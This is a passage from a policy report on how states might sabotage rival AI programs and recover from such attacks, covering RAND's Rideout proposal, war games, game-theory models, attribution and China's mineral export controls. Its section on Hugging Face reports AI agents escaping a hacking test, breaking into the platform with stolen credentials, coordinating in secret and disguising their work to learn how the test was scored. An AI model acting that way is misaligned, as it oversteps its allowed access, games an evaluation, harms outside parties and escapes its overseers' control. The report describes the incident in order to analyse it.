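In the best case, the developer has a clean checkpoint from the day before the attack and moves at once to the country's second-largest site. If checking the files and restarting takes two weeks, the American run finishes about two months late, mainly because Abilene is smaller than Colossus 2, and the Chinese run finishes less than one month late. This assumes that the owners of the second sites give them up immediately and that the chips there can run the software without major changes.

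If the developer can move but has to train the model from the beginning, the delay rises to about six months for the United States and four for China. In this case, distrust of the backups delays both countries more than the destruction of the site does.

In the worst case, the developer gets no capacity from anyone else, can't trust its backups and waits until the site is back to its full size. Rebuilding would take 21 months in the United States at the original pace of Colossus 2, and about 24 months in China at the pace of Horinger. The developer would then have to repeat three months of training, so the model would be about 24 months late in the United States and 27 in China.

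Whether recovery takes two months or 24 depends much more on the owner's access to other chips than on the damage. A 24-month recovery is improbable in the United States as long as other large sites survive, because a government that considered the model vital would be unlikely to let those sites keep running chatbots for two years. It is somewhat more plausible if the government cares little about the program and the company has to recover as an ordinary business that has lost a $40 billion asset.

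If advanced chip factories are also lost, we assume that replacing them takes three years for those that supply the United States and five for China's, since export controls also restrict China's access to chipmaking machines. We assume that losing key staff adds three months if experienced people from other companies can take over and a year if they can't. These assumptions are much weaker than the estimates for data centers, and the staff figures are guesses.

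| What the attack destroys | United States, best | United States, worst | China, best | China, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest site | 2 months | 24 months | 1 month | 27 months |
| The site and chip factories | 2 months | 39 months | 1 month | 63 months |
| The site and key staff | 5 months | 36 months | 4 months | 39 months |

*Estimated delay to the interrupted model.*

Losing the chip factories doesn't change the best case, because the developer finishes this model on existing chips. It would badly set back later models, however. If chip sales kept growing at 2.5 times a year, manufacturers would sell about 73 million H100 equivalents in 2027, enough for 50 sites the size of Colossus 2. If the factories stopped for that year, the world would end it with about 60% less AI computing power than expected.

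An attack on chip factories would therefore be far more serious than one on any single data center. It would also be far less selective, because many of the factories that supply American companies are in Taiwan, and an attack on them would harm customers all over the world, quite possibly including the attacker.

Key staff are also difficult to replace because the people who know why an earlier run failed, or which settings make a new one unstable, may have written little of it down. The United States has at least five developers with large research programs, and China has several, so no single team holds all of either country's knowledge. But competitors' staff would need time to understand unfamiliar code, and some might not want to work for a program that an enemy had just attacked.

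### How much of a lead the delay would cost

A delay matters only relative to a rival's progress. Goujon and colleagues rate the AI models of China and the G7+ countries as equal. If they are right, an American program would fall about two months behind even in the best case, provided China's program continued undisturbed. If the United States had a six-month lead, the same attack would leave it four months ahead.

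In estimating how MAIM might play out, Delaney treated sabotage as serious if it delayed American AI by at least six months. Destroying the largest site wouldn't cause that long a delay in the best case for the developer, but it might if the developer couldn't trust its backups or if other companies refused to give up their chips. An attacker could not know in advance which of these would happen, so it would risk retaliation for a delay that might be as short as two months.

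Losing the site could also delay a developer's research less than it delays the current model. Much of a developer's computing power goes to experiments, and in 2024 OpenAI used more for these than for the final training of its models, according to Epoch. Researchers with chips at other sites could continue their experiments while the interrupted run waited, so the next model might be delayed by less than this one. Using those chips to finish the current model would slow the experiments.

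A short delay would matter more if AI systems were already doing most of the research. If they had made progress five times as fast, a two-month delay without them would lose as much progress as a ten-month delay did before, and a rival with a working program could pull far ahead. The ability to recover within a few months might therefore be quite reassuring today but nearly useless during an intelligence recursion.

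### Which functions rebuilding supplies

Rebuilding provides the first function, survival, in a limited way. The program survives the attack, as do any models that the armed forces or cyber units need to retaliate. The United States needs little preparation for this beyond keeping clean copies in several places and having a way to reassign chips. China can also continue training but would have much more trouble replacing what it lost, especially after a second or third attack.

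Rebuilding doesn't punish the attacker, since the owner pays tens of billions of dollars for it and the attacker pays nothing. The prospect of a quick recovery may discourage a cautious government, but one that expects gaining even two months to be decisive has no additional punishment to fear.

The third function, patience, depends on how far ahead the state is. A state with a year's lead that expects to resume training in a few weeks can take time to find out who attacked it. If it is level with its rival, or expects its rival to begin an intelligence recursion soon, waiting is too risky even if all its files are safe. It may decide that the quickest way to restore its position is to disable the rival's program too.

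## RAND's proposal for AI programs that can ride out an attack

A state that thinks it has only weeks to restore its position after an attack has a strong reason to hit back at once. Frelinger and Mueller, writing for RAND in April 2026, designed their "AGI Rideout" strategy to remove that reason. To ride out an attack is to absorb it and keep functioning without having to respond immediately. Nuclear planners used the phrase for forces that could wait until enemy warheads had landed before launching their own. Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea to everything that produces American AI, including companies, data centers, chips and people.

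### The fear of an unbeatable first mover

The strategy responds to the belief that the first state with AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If governments hold this belief, they will all want to race, and whichever is losing may want to attack, even if the belief is wrong. Mueller had already argued, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that stability depends less on how fast AGI arrives than on what leaders expect from it.

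Exercises that RAND ran about the period just after AGI appears provide some evidence of this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The belief clearly changed their advice, though people in an exercise may not behave as a president would.

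*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog's critique of Rideout, lists five assumptions that Frelinger and Mueller think a sprint to AGI relies on: the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, the resulting advantage lasts, rivals don't attack in the meantime, and the disruption at home stays manageable. If each assumption were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five hold would be only about one in three.

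The third assumption is the most disputed. RAND researchers describe two views. In the first, rivals invest and imitate until they catch up, as they have with earlier technologies, and the only uncertainty is how fast. In the second, AGI lets the leader make its lead permanent. According to the blog, Frelinger and Mueller lean toward the first view because organizations change slowly and fast followers may catch up.

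James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives another reason to doubt that losing the race would be fatal. He thinks a state with well-designed nuclear forces could still deter an invasion by a rival with AGI. The state could move its launchers unpredictably, use decoys and keep critical systems off networks, and the rival could never fully test a disarming strike beforehand. If he is right, a government that is losing has less reason to risk sabotage.

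Timing also matters, because riding out an attack is a much better plan if advanced AI arrives later and takes years to absorb. Mueller assumed in 2025 that AGI would not appear before the 2030s and that economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it. In the same collection, Miles Brundage forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

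### What the strategy would protect

Under Rideout, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI might give an adversary. Frelinger and Mueller say the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry inspired the proposal. The first effort resembles the move to missile submarines and hardened underground silos, and the second resembles the constant work of keeping those forces ahead of better sensors and defenses.

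Mueller's earlier chapter describes the kinds of protection available:

- active defenses that stop an attack before it reaches its target
- concealment and deception
- hardening, which means something different for a data center facing a missile, software facing a hacker, and an employee whom someone might bribe or kill
- redundancy, including spare capacity in allied countries, and the ability to rebuild

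An attacker can target whatever the defender leaves unprotected, so a partial scheme may offer little protection. Mueller recommends having teams play the attacker to find weaknesses, since the worst ones might not be obvious.

Together, the two parts are supposed to deter conflict by making an attack less rewarding. A rival that expects the American program to survive has less to gain from sabotaging it, and one that expects countermeasures to its new weapons has less reason to use them to start a war. American leaders would also be under less pressure to attack first.

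Frelinger and Mueller don't present Rideout as a way to win the race or to slow it down. It sets no limit on training or research, but it can still slow them. Mueller acknowledged that security measures and duplicate investments make AI development less efficient. For example, a company that keeps a tenth of its chips in reserve has a tenth fewer for current research. Protection must also be paid for in advance, whereas a government can threaten retaliation cheaply and bears the full cost only if it carries out the threat. *Analytical Evaluation Report* quotes Frelinger and Mueller as calling Rideout a "relatively low-cost strategy" and doubts this, given how much hardening, dispersal and intelligence work it would take.

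According to the blog, Frelinger and Mueller would also create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, with the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office coordinating the work. Their position is contradictory, according to the blog, because they criticize MAIM for assuming that governments can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet their own plan relies on spotting dangerous military uses of AI early.

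The criticism is fair up to a point, but mistakes would have very different consequences under the two strategies. A false alarm might lead a government following MAIM to attack a data center, while a government following Rideout would waste money on an unneeded countermeasure. A missed warning could still be serious under Rideout, since a countermeasure that takes two years to develop is of little use against a weapon that will be ready in one.

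### Two other arguments for resilience

Mazarr, also at RAND, proposes what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, because the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first, while MAIM makes striking first standing policy. He also doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

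Mazarr's alternative has four elements. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would learn as much as possible about AI programs in China and elsewhere, and improve its ability to work out who was behind an attack. It would also keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. The fourth and most important element is resilience, both in the AI industry and in society as a whole. The measures he lists range from dispersing and defending data centers to disaster recovery and training the population.

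Mazarr admits that the two governments can't rely much on promises when they trust each other so little. His case depends more on how he expects superintelligence to arrive, which is through many small steps and much sooner in some fields than in others. No single step would then give one side complete dominance. The more immediate dangers would be individuals using AI to design a pathogen or attack infrastructure, or AI systems causing harm on their own, and neither country could remove these dangers by bombing the other. He accepts that this could all change if a single decisive threshold appeared.

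*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a third RAND paper, is about accidents and misuse, not sabotage. Jackson expects AI systems to cause frequent damage once they are part of complicated networks that nobody fully understands. A country's net gain from AI is therefore the benefit minus the cost of these incidents, and a country that handles them well could overtake one that developed advanced AI first. In his illustration, the second country's costs are only 5% lower than the first's.

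Some invented numbers show when this works. Suppose advanced AI brings a country 100 units of benefit a year, and the winner has a two-year head start:

- if incidents cost the winner 95 a year, it keeps 5 and the runner-up keeps 9.75, so the runner-up makes up the 10-unit head start in a little over two years
- if incidents cost the winner 20 a year, it keeps 80 and the runner-up keeps 81, so catching up takes 160 years

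Resilience of this kind can reverse the result only when AI does almost as much harm as good and the winner doesn't use its lead to hold the runner-up back. Jackson's argument can make losing the race look less frightening, but probably not to a government that expects its rival to entrench itself.

| | Frelinger and Mueller | Mazarr | Jackson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Conflict caused by fear of an unbeatable first mover | A growing series of AI-enabled threats, and the temptation of preventive war | Accidents, misuse and disruption as AI spreads |
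| What should be resilient | The AI ecosystem, with countermeasures against new AI-enabled weapons | The AI ecosystem and society as a whole | Companies, infrastructure and governments exposed to AI risks |
| What the country gains | Time and more options | Less fear of a sudden loss of power | More of AI's benefits left after its costs |

### A program that survives but does not punish

Ride-out does best on survival, the first function of a second strike. But unlike a missile submarine, a data center that survives an attack can't strike back. It can go on training models, but the victim would have to retaliate by other means, most of which would have survived even without ride-out.

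A resilient program does almost nothing for the second function, imposing costs on the attacker, because it only reduces what the attacker gains. Mueller points out that even denial depends on the attack being reasonably expensive, because an attacker has little reason not to try a cheap attack, however unlikely it is to work.

Attacks on AI can be very cheap. Suppose that delaying a rival's program is worth $1 billion to an attacker, and that an attack costs $5 million, the price of 100 drones in the earlier example from the Gulf. If protection cuts the chance of success from 50% to 5%, the expected gain falls from $500 million to $50 million, which is still ten times the cost. The attack would stop being worthwhile only if the chance of success fell below 0.5%. A defender that can't reduce the chance that far needs to add some punishment.

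Mueller's chapter treats punishment as a separate approach that states can combine with protection. He doubts that sabotaging the attacker's AI program in return would be enough, and larger threats face the familiar problems of credibility and attribution. Mazarr says more explicitly that resilience should have the same effect as guaranteed retaliation. He wants the victim to remain able to retaliate "across a wide range of tools", but he doesn't specify the tools or explain why an attacker would find them credible.

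The best reason to adopt ride-out is that it gives a government time before it has to respond. A government that knows its program will recover can spend a month establishing who attacked it, and so avoid starting a war over what turns out to be a software fault. Threatening retaliation alone doesn't provide this time, because retaliation doesn't restore the program.

But a country can be patient only while it can tolerate a delay. *Analytical Evaluation Report* objects that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, riding out an attack might only postpone a country's irrelevance. A recovery time that is adequate today could be far too long during such an intelligence recursion. This is the most serious weakness in the strategy, because the country would lose its patience in the situation that frightens governments most.

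### Whether resilience protects a state that is racing

MAIM's case against fortification was that a rival may see a protected AI program as an unstoppable bid for dominance. Rideout is open to this objection because the measures it recommends, including hardened data centers and training spread over many sites, are largely the ones Delaney suggested for people who want the United States to race ahead. A foreign government would see the same construction whatever the Americans' purpose.

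The danger is greatest while the protection is incomplete. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that an American project will turn out to be a bid for dominance. It can attack now, or wait and attack only if its fears prove right. Let K be the rival's loss from carrying out an attack, and H its loss from failing to stop a real bid. Assume that an attack either stops the project for good or has no effect, and that the rival would recognize a real bid in time.

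If an attack has a 60% chance of success now and later, the expected losses are:

- attack now: K + 0.3 × 0.4H = K + 0.12H
- wait: 0.3 × (K + 0.4H) = 0.3K + 0.12H

Waiting is always better for the rival, because an attack is just as likely to succeed later and may never be needed. But if hardening will cut the later chance of success to 20%, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3K + 0.24H, and attacking now is the better choice when H is more than about six times K. A government that fears permanent domination could easily believe that H is that large. Hardening then makes an early attack attractive even though the project is probably harmless.

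The attack might also be heavier, since better cybersecurity would close off the quieter kinds of sabotage first.

Frelinger and Mueller's statement that Rideout isn't a plan for winning the race is a weak answer to this objection, because the rival is worried about what the protected program could do, and American intentions can change. Mueller's chapter has two better answers. One is that protecting an AI ecosystem, unlike building more missiles, gives a country little additional offensive power. This is true of walls, backups and spare transformers, but it doesn't do much to reassure a rival that fears the superintelligence someone may build behind the walls.

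His stronger answer is that the American AI ecosystem is already so large and varied that an attacker would struggle to disable it, and that making it vulnerable enough to reassure China would also be difficult. Extra protection is less likely to provoke an attack if the attack was already unlikely to succeed. In the example, if an attack on the project had only a 25% chance of success to begin with, cutting this to 20% would make attacking now worthwhile only if H were more than about 47 times K.

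This answer works better for the United States than for China. China would need much longer than the United States to replace the chips lost at its largest site, so an American attack could accomplish more, and Chinese measures to prevent one would do more to weaken Washington's threats. If both countries adopted ride-out, the American government might be the one that believed it was losing its chance to attack.

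Mueller admits that a state cannot maximize both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures its rival. He suggests limiting the damage by not exaggerating what AGI will do for American power and by talking to China about shared risks. He also notes that China's leaders may be content to follow closely and copy American advances, in which case sabotage would destroy research they hoped to use. All of this could weaken the motive for an early attack, but it does not remove that motive if a rival becomes convinced that the race is nearly over.

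### Protecting the country without protecting the leading project

Much of the objection no longer applies if a government chooses carefully what to make resilient. A hospital that can work without its usual software, a power company with spare transformers, or an army that can fight with its networks down makes a country safer from AI-enabled attacks without making its leading AI project harder to sabotage. Only resilience in the project itself, such as a hardened training site or a reserve of chips for the next run, directly protects a state that is racing.

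The two kinds of resilience have nearly opposite effects on a rival's position. If China's economy and armed forces could withstand anything an American AGI was likely to do, China would have less need to attack the American project. If the American project could withstand Chinese sabotage, China would have fewer ways to stop it. Jackson's measures are almost entirely of the first kind, while Mazarr's proposals include both, as do Frelinger and Mueller's.

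A country that could withstand attacks on its power grid would have less to fear from retaliation, so its leaders might race more boldly. Critics of shielding cities raised a similar objection during the Cold War. Some of the equipment that keeps a country running through an attack could also keep its AI program going. The chips that run an army's logistics software could complete an interrupted training run, and a stronger grid would supply power to data centers as well as hospitals.

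As a compromise, the government could protect the country's ability to run its existing models, which takes far fewer chips than training new ones. It could keep clean copies of those models and run them at small, well-defended sites, while leaving the largest training sites unfortified and open to inspection. A rival could then still interrupt a dangerous training run without disabling the country's hospitals or armed forces. This arrangement would become less useful during an intelligence recursion, when AI systems would do the research and the chips running them would be part of the leading project.

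### What governments and companies have done so far

Governments have adopted policies for managing the risks of AI, but mainly with accidents and misuse in mind. According to Jackson, China's AI+ policy calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the country's new five-year plan discusses a system for managing risk throughout an AI system's life. The European Union's AI Act addresses similar concerns. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 emphasizes speed, though it includes some work on risk. Jackson finds that none of these policies treats a country's ability to manage AI risks as an advantage over its rivals.

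Companies already use several measures that Rideout would call for, usually for commercial reasons. Cloud providers keep separate availability zones and backup generators because customers dislike outages, and some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf had copies of their data in distant regions before the drone attacks. The UAE's idea of replacing a single giant campus with a network of data centers is closer to the RAND proposals because the war prompted it, but the government was still considering it in September 2026. A state hardening its leading AI project against sabotage would have good reasons to keep that quiet, so public announcements are a poor guide to how much hardening is under way.

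Much of the resilience of American AI comes from competition, because several companies each wanted their own enormous data center. But competition gives none of them a reason to pay for protection against a foreign state. Mueller expects them to resist giving up efficiency for resilience unless someone convinces them it is necessary. A government that wanted more resilience than competition provides would probably have to pay for it or require it by law.

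## War games in which each side sabotages the other's AI program

Sabotaging the attacker's own AI program is the response that most resembles a second strike, because resilience doesn't punish an attacker. No two governments have openly exchanged such attacks, so most of the evidence about what would happen comes from war games and simple mathematical models.

### Games that include sabotage

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, offers a tabletop exercise alongside *AI 2027*, its scenario about a race to superintelligence. The group held roughly 25 of these exercises while writing the scenario, according to a blogger's teaching guide that is also titled *AI 2027*. Players represent the American and Chinese governments, AI companies, Europe, the AI safety community and the AI systems. Whoever plays the AIs draws their goals at random, and these goals may match human wishes,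 conflict with them or do some of both.

The organizers also vary the starting conditions. In one version, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and the humans won easily because they paused development. In another, China had those qualities and also refused to accept American dominance, but the AIs won easily. A participant noted that China had much less leverage than the United States. The second result comes from only one game, but it fits badly with MAIM, which requires the trailing state to be able to stop the leader.

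Superintelligence Rising is another exercise in which the United States and China compete to build advanced AI. A researcher at MIRI wrote in April 2025 that in both this game and AI 2027, the two countries commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Each country kept developing AI, but more slowly. The researcher had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. The researcher acknowledges that the sample is limited, and the essay doesn't include the number of games or the rules for deciding how much damage an attack did.

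The researcher called this pattern stable, and it was in the sense that neither side gave up or went to war. But it is poor evidence that retaliating in kind deters sabotage, because both sides kept sabotaging even though they could expect the same in return.

Players of Intelligence Rising, which has a similar name but may be unrelated, have gone further. The game usually has four teams representing governments and technology companies, and Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games of it. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the game's developers said this concern had grown over time. Chip supply disruptions in these games slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

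RAND designed a game called Breakwater specifically to study attacks on a rival's AI program. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists the research questions behind it: when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other down, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks that players accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The paper describes the lessons from the early games as initial observations and hypotheses.

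Another RAND paper, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, suggests that preventive attacks are most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the first state to get it will stay ahead. Import AI takes this to mean that the state in the lead is the more likely attacker. MAIM mostly concerns attacks by the state that is behind, and the difference matters because a reply in kind works much better against a state that is ahead.

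### How much the games prove

The organizers of a game have to decide how many months an attack delays its victim. If they believe that developers can restore files and move to other data centers, sabotage in their game will slow a program but rarely stop it. The result then mostly reflects that belief, not the players' decisions, so the games don't provide independent evidence that a program can recover. The belief may well be right, since Iran recovered from Stuxnet and the United States could probably finish an interrupted training run on other chips.

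The goals that organizers give players also affect how often the players attack. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, which describes a game for about 50 people, considers giving each faction its own winning conditions, with everyone losing if the AI wins. Players would then have a reason to hold the AI back together while sabotaging one another. The designer thinks the alternative, having no winning conditions, would feel more scientific but less satisfying to play. Frequent sabotage in the first kind of game might reflect the scoring more than how governments would behave.

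Results from one game also may not hold in another. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a war game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. Earlier studies had led the organizers to expect escalation, but the two countries avoided war. They avoided it again after the organizers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons.

Timothy Heath of RAND raised a broader objection in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* (2023). He argued that combat games can reveal military problems, but political questions such as deterrence need different information, and it is extremely hard to design one game that handles both rigorously. An exercise might model the destruction of a data center in great detail and still poorly predict whether a president would order it.

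The samples are also small. Even if sabotage had failed to stop a program in each of 25 independent games, the true chance of stopping one could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Games with the same designers and similar rules are not independent, so they provide less evidence. Larger samples are possible. One war game about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems had 580 players in 115 teams. The riskiest behavior came from players whose access to the enemy's systems made them overconfident, and fear of being vulnerable was less dangerous. If the same is true of AI, a government confident that it can sabotage a rival may be more dangerous than one that feels vulnerable.

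### Why both sides might keep attacking

Game theory offers one explanation for the pattern the MIRI researcher saw. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. In the first version of the model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for the two countries to sabotage each other.

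Some invented payoffs show how this works, with A's payoff first in each pair:

| | B holds back | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If B sabotages, A gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by holding back. A therefore sabotages in either case, and so does B. They end up with 1 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had held back.

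The threat of a reply can change this if the two countries expect to face the same choice again. Suppose each holds back until the other attacks, and then sabotages in every later round. An attacker gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in each round after that. If p is the chance of another round after each one, the expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p), so the threat is enough when

2p/(1 − p) ≥ 1

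which means that p must be at least one in three. In the early years of a long rivalry, p is probably high. It falls as one side gets close to superintelligence, because a decisive lead would end the game. The threat of sabotage in return would then stop working shortly before the finish, when the temptation to attack is greatest.

Root also found that repeated rounds, possible preemptive strikes and the prospect that AGI would lead to "wonder weapons" made the competition worse. But conditions for cooperation could appear when Root added the growing risks of misuse, proliferation and AI systems that don't do what their developers intend.

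Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude, more hopefully, in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Their argument is about restraint in development, while Root's players also choose whether to attack, but both arguments depend heavily on the payoffs. If attacking a country that holds back were worth only 2 in the table, perhaps because it would make a shared disaster more likely, neither side would want to attack first. Each would still attack if it expected the other to, since attacking would then be worth 1 and holding back 0. They would need some reason to trust each other, which secret sabotage would destroy.

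### A lead of 12 months

Suppose A will have a decisive AI system in 24 months and B in 36, so A leads by 12 months. B sabotages A's program and delays it by nine months. A replies by sabotaging B's program, which also delays it by nine months.

| | A finishes | B finishes | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| After B's attack | Month 33 | Month 36 | 3 months |
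| After A's reply | Month 33 | Month 45 | 12 months |

A's reply cancels everything B gained in the race, but A still finishes nine months late. If B attacked to gain time to protect its nuclear forces or negotiate a treaty, it keeps that time whatever A does to B's program. The reply delays B's program by nine months, which may not matter much to a government that never expected to win.

A third competitor, C, would benefit from the exchange. If C was going to finish in month 39, it started three months behind B and 15 months behind A. After the exchange, it is six months ahead of B and six months behind A. This gives A and B a reason not to sabotage each other, provided they think C is a serious competitor.

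Continuing sabotage, as in the games, can widen the leader's lead even when it slows both sides equally. Suppose each side's attacks delay the other by three months in every 12, so both programs run at three-quarters of their normal speed. A's remaining 24 months of work then take 32, and B's 36 take 48, so A's lead grows from 12 months to 16. For a state that is behind, starting such an exchange therefore makes sense mainly if it wants delay for its own sake or can do more damage than it receives.

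### When a reply in kind deters

Whether the threat of a reply would have stopped B depends on how much B values each program's progress. Let a be the number of months B's attack costs A, and r the number A's reply would cost B. Let g be the value to B of each month that A loses, c the cost to B of each month that it loses itself, and q the chance that A replies. If the attack itself costs nothing, B is better off holding back when

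q × c × r > g × a

With a set at nine months, the reply has to be longer than the following:

| B's position | Reply needed if it is certain | Reply needed if its chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| B values its own program three times as much as A's delay | 3 months | 6 months |
| B cares only about the gap, so both matter equally | 9 months | 18 months |
| B mainly wants delay and values its own program a tenth as much | 90 months | 180 months |
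| B has no leading program to lose | No reply is long enough | No reply is long enough |

The second row shows why an equal reply is a weak threat even against a competitor that cares about its place in the race. If A is certain to reply, B ends up where it began and has lost nothing by trying. If there is a 50% chance that A won't reply, B can expect to close the gap by four and a half months. To deter B, A has to threaten more damage than it suffered, and B may then regard the reply as a new attack.

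In the third row, the reply would have to set B back by more than seven years. Sabotage is unlikely to delay a program that long if it can recover files and buy chips. The last row fits Iran when it attacked Amazon's data centers. In that case, A would have to respond with something other than sabotage, such as trade controls or military force.

Replies in kind are most useful against the leader. If A attacked first and delayed B by nine months, A's lead would grow from 12 months to 21, and an equal reply would bring it back to 12. Because A was already ahead, the extra lead may matter little to it, while each month lost from its own program postpones a great prize. That puts A near the first row of the table, where the threat of a delay of just over three months is enough to deter it. This is encouraging if Import AI is right about who is most likely to attack, but the threat would do little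 to deter a desperate follower.

The calculation assumes that both sides know how much damage they have done, but they may disagree badly about it. Suppose B expects its attack to delay A by four months, but it delays A by nine. A delays B by nine months in return and thinks this is fair. B thinks the delay is five months too long and may attack again.

Leaders might not agree on which side is ahead either. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period of technological ambiguity before AGI arrives, which increases the risk of miscalculation. She therefore thinks getting through that period faster could make the rivalry more stable.

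Retaliation in kind also has to come before the attacker finishes. Suppose A is two months from success and B is three months away when B's attack sets A back nine months. A then has three months to establish who did it, get a decision from its government and disable B's program. After that, B will have a working system, and it will be too late for A to delay B's program in return. A country that relies on retaliating in kind therefore has little time to respond in a close race, though it may have plenty if both sides are years from finishing.

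### Attribution

A has to know that it has been attacked before it can reply. The MIRI researcher points out that developers follow a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice serious interference well before the run ended. But a sudden loss of performance could also come from a mistake in the code, faulty chips or bad data, so even with good monitoring, A may know that something is wrong but not why.

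Traces that point to B are weaker evidence than they seem if sabotage is rare. Suppose B caused 10 of the last 100 serious failures at A's data centers. Investigators find signs of B's involvement in eight of those 10 cases and misleading signs of it in nine of the other 90. They would blame B 17 times and be right eight times, or 47% of the time. With one false alarm instead of nine, they would be right 89% of the time.

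A government facing a 47% chance might reasonably wait for better evidence. But the possibility that A will wait lowers q, so A needs a longer reply to deter B. Acting on weak evidence is also risky. If an accidental software fault delays A by nine months and A wrongly delays B by nine months in reply, B will believe that A attacked it without provocation. An equal reply from B would put A's completion at month 42 and B's at month 45, leaving A 18 months late with a lead of three months.

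RAND's exercises suggest that governments would find this difficult. In one series, participants played senior advisers to the American president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A facilitator played the national security adviser, while the participants diagnosed the problem, considered options from their staffs and recommended a response. After four runs, Predd and colleagues concluded that attribution was a key need in shaping the international response.

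A second series came closer to sabotage of an AI program. In seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, China first exploited American discontent about AI with an influence campaign, then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Predd and colleagues report that the players struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond in time, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to separate. The players also thought that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be inadequate. A real government would have intelligence agencies working on the question for weeks rather than two hours, but it would also face an opponent that had spent months hiding its part.

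A secret reply lowers the risk of open war and can restore A's lead, but neither B nor any other country considering an attack learns that A will retaliate. MAIM's anonymous warnings have the same drawback.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. No government or anyone at OpenAI ordered the attack. CSIS's *Red Kraken* explains that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities when they gained access to the internet. They broke into Hugging Face to complete the test, using stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws.

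Croxton (2026) reports in *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* that hundreds of agents worked together and disguised what they were doing. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Investigators who saw only the victim's side might easily have mistaken the attack for the work of a large intelligence agency.

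The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. Even though OpenAI was running the agents, it took about a week after the attack ended to discover its part. A foreign government without access to OpenAI's records would probably have taken longer.

The consequences could have been much worse if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company and the victim had been an American AI developer. American investigators might have correctly traced the attack to computers in China but wrongly concluded that Beijing had ordered it. The Chinese government might not have known about the attack either, and its sincere denial would have sounded the same as a lie.

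Such an attack also weakens deterrence in a way that better tracing can't fix. A threat to disable B's AI program can influence B's leaders, but not agents that are trying to complete a test without orders from those leaders. The threat might still persuade B to make its companies contain their agents more carefully, but only if A held B responsible for accidents as well as deliberate attacks. A badly run test at a private company could then start the exchange that both governments were trying to avoid.

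## China's mineral export controls as a reply to chip restrictions

Governments announce export controls publicly, so the target country knows who is responsible. American chip controls have held back China's AI program since October 2022. China has replied by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs, and these restrictions are the best real case of economic retaliation on behalf of an AI program.

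Unlike sabotage, American chip restrictions leave Chinese developers with the chips they already have, and the American government can lift the restrictions at any time. China might respond far more strongly if someone destroyed one of its data centers. Its mineral controls are therefore better evidence of how much economic retaliation can achieve than of when a government would resort to it.

### From chip controls to a minerals ban

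On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department issued two rules to limit China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how the department widened the rules a year later to cover less capable chips and more kinds of equipment. The department also extended license requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from going through intermediaries.

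China's first mineral controls in the dispute over chips took effect in August 2023. They covered gallium, used in power electronics and radio chips, and germanium, used in infrared optics and optical fiber. Gallium prices rose sharply and buyers rushed to find other sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. China later added antimony, used in flame retardants and semiconductors.

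The link to chips was much clearer in December 2024. On 2 December, the United States announced new controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce banned nearly all exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, also banned exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to American military users. The ministry threatened legal action against anyone in a third country who passed the banned materials on.

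The ministry gave national security as its reason for the ban and did not mention American chip controls, but Kurtenbach (2024), in *China bans exports to U.S. of key high-tech materials*, reported the ban as retaliation for them.

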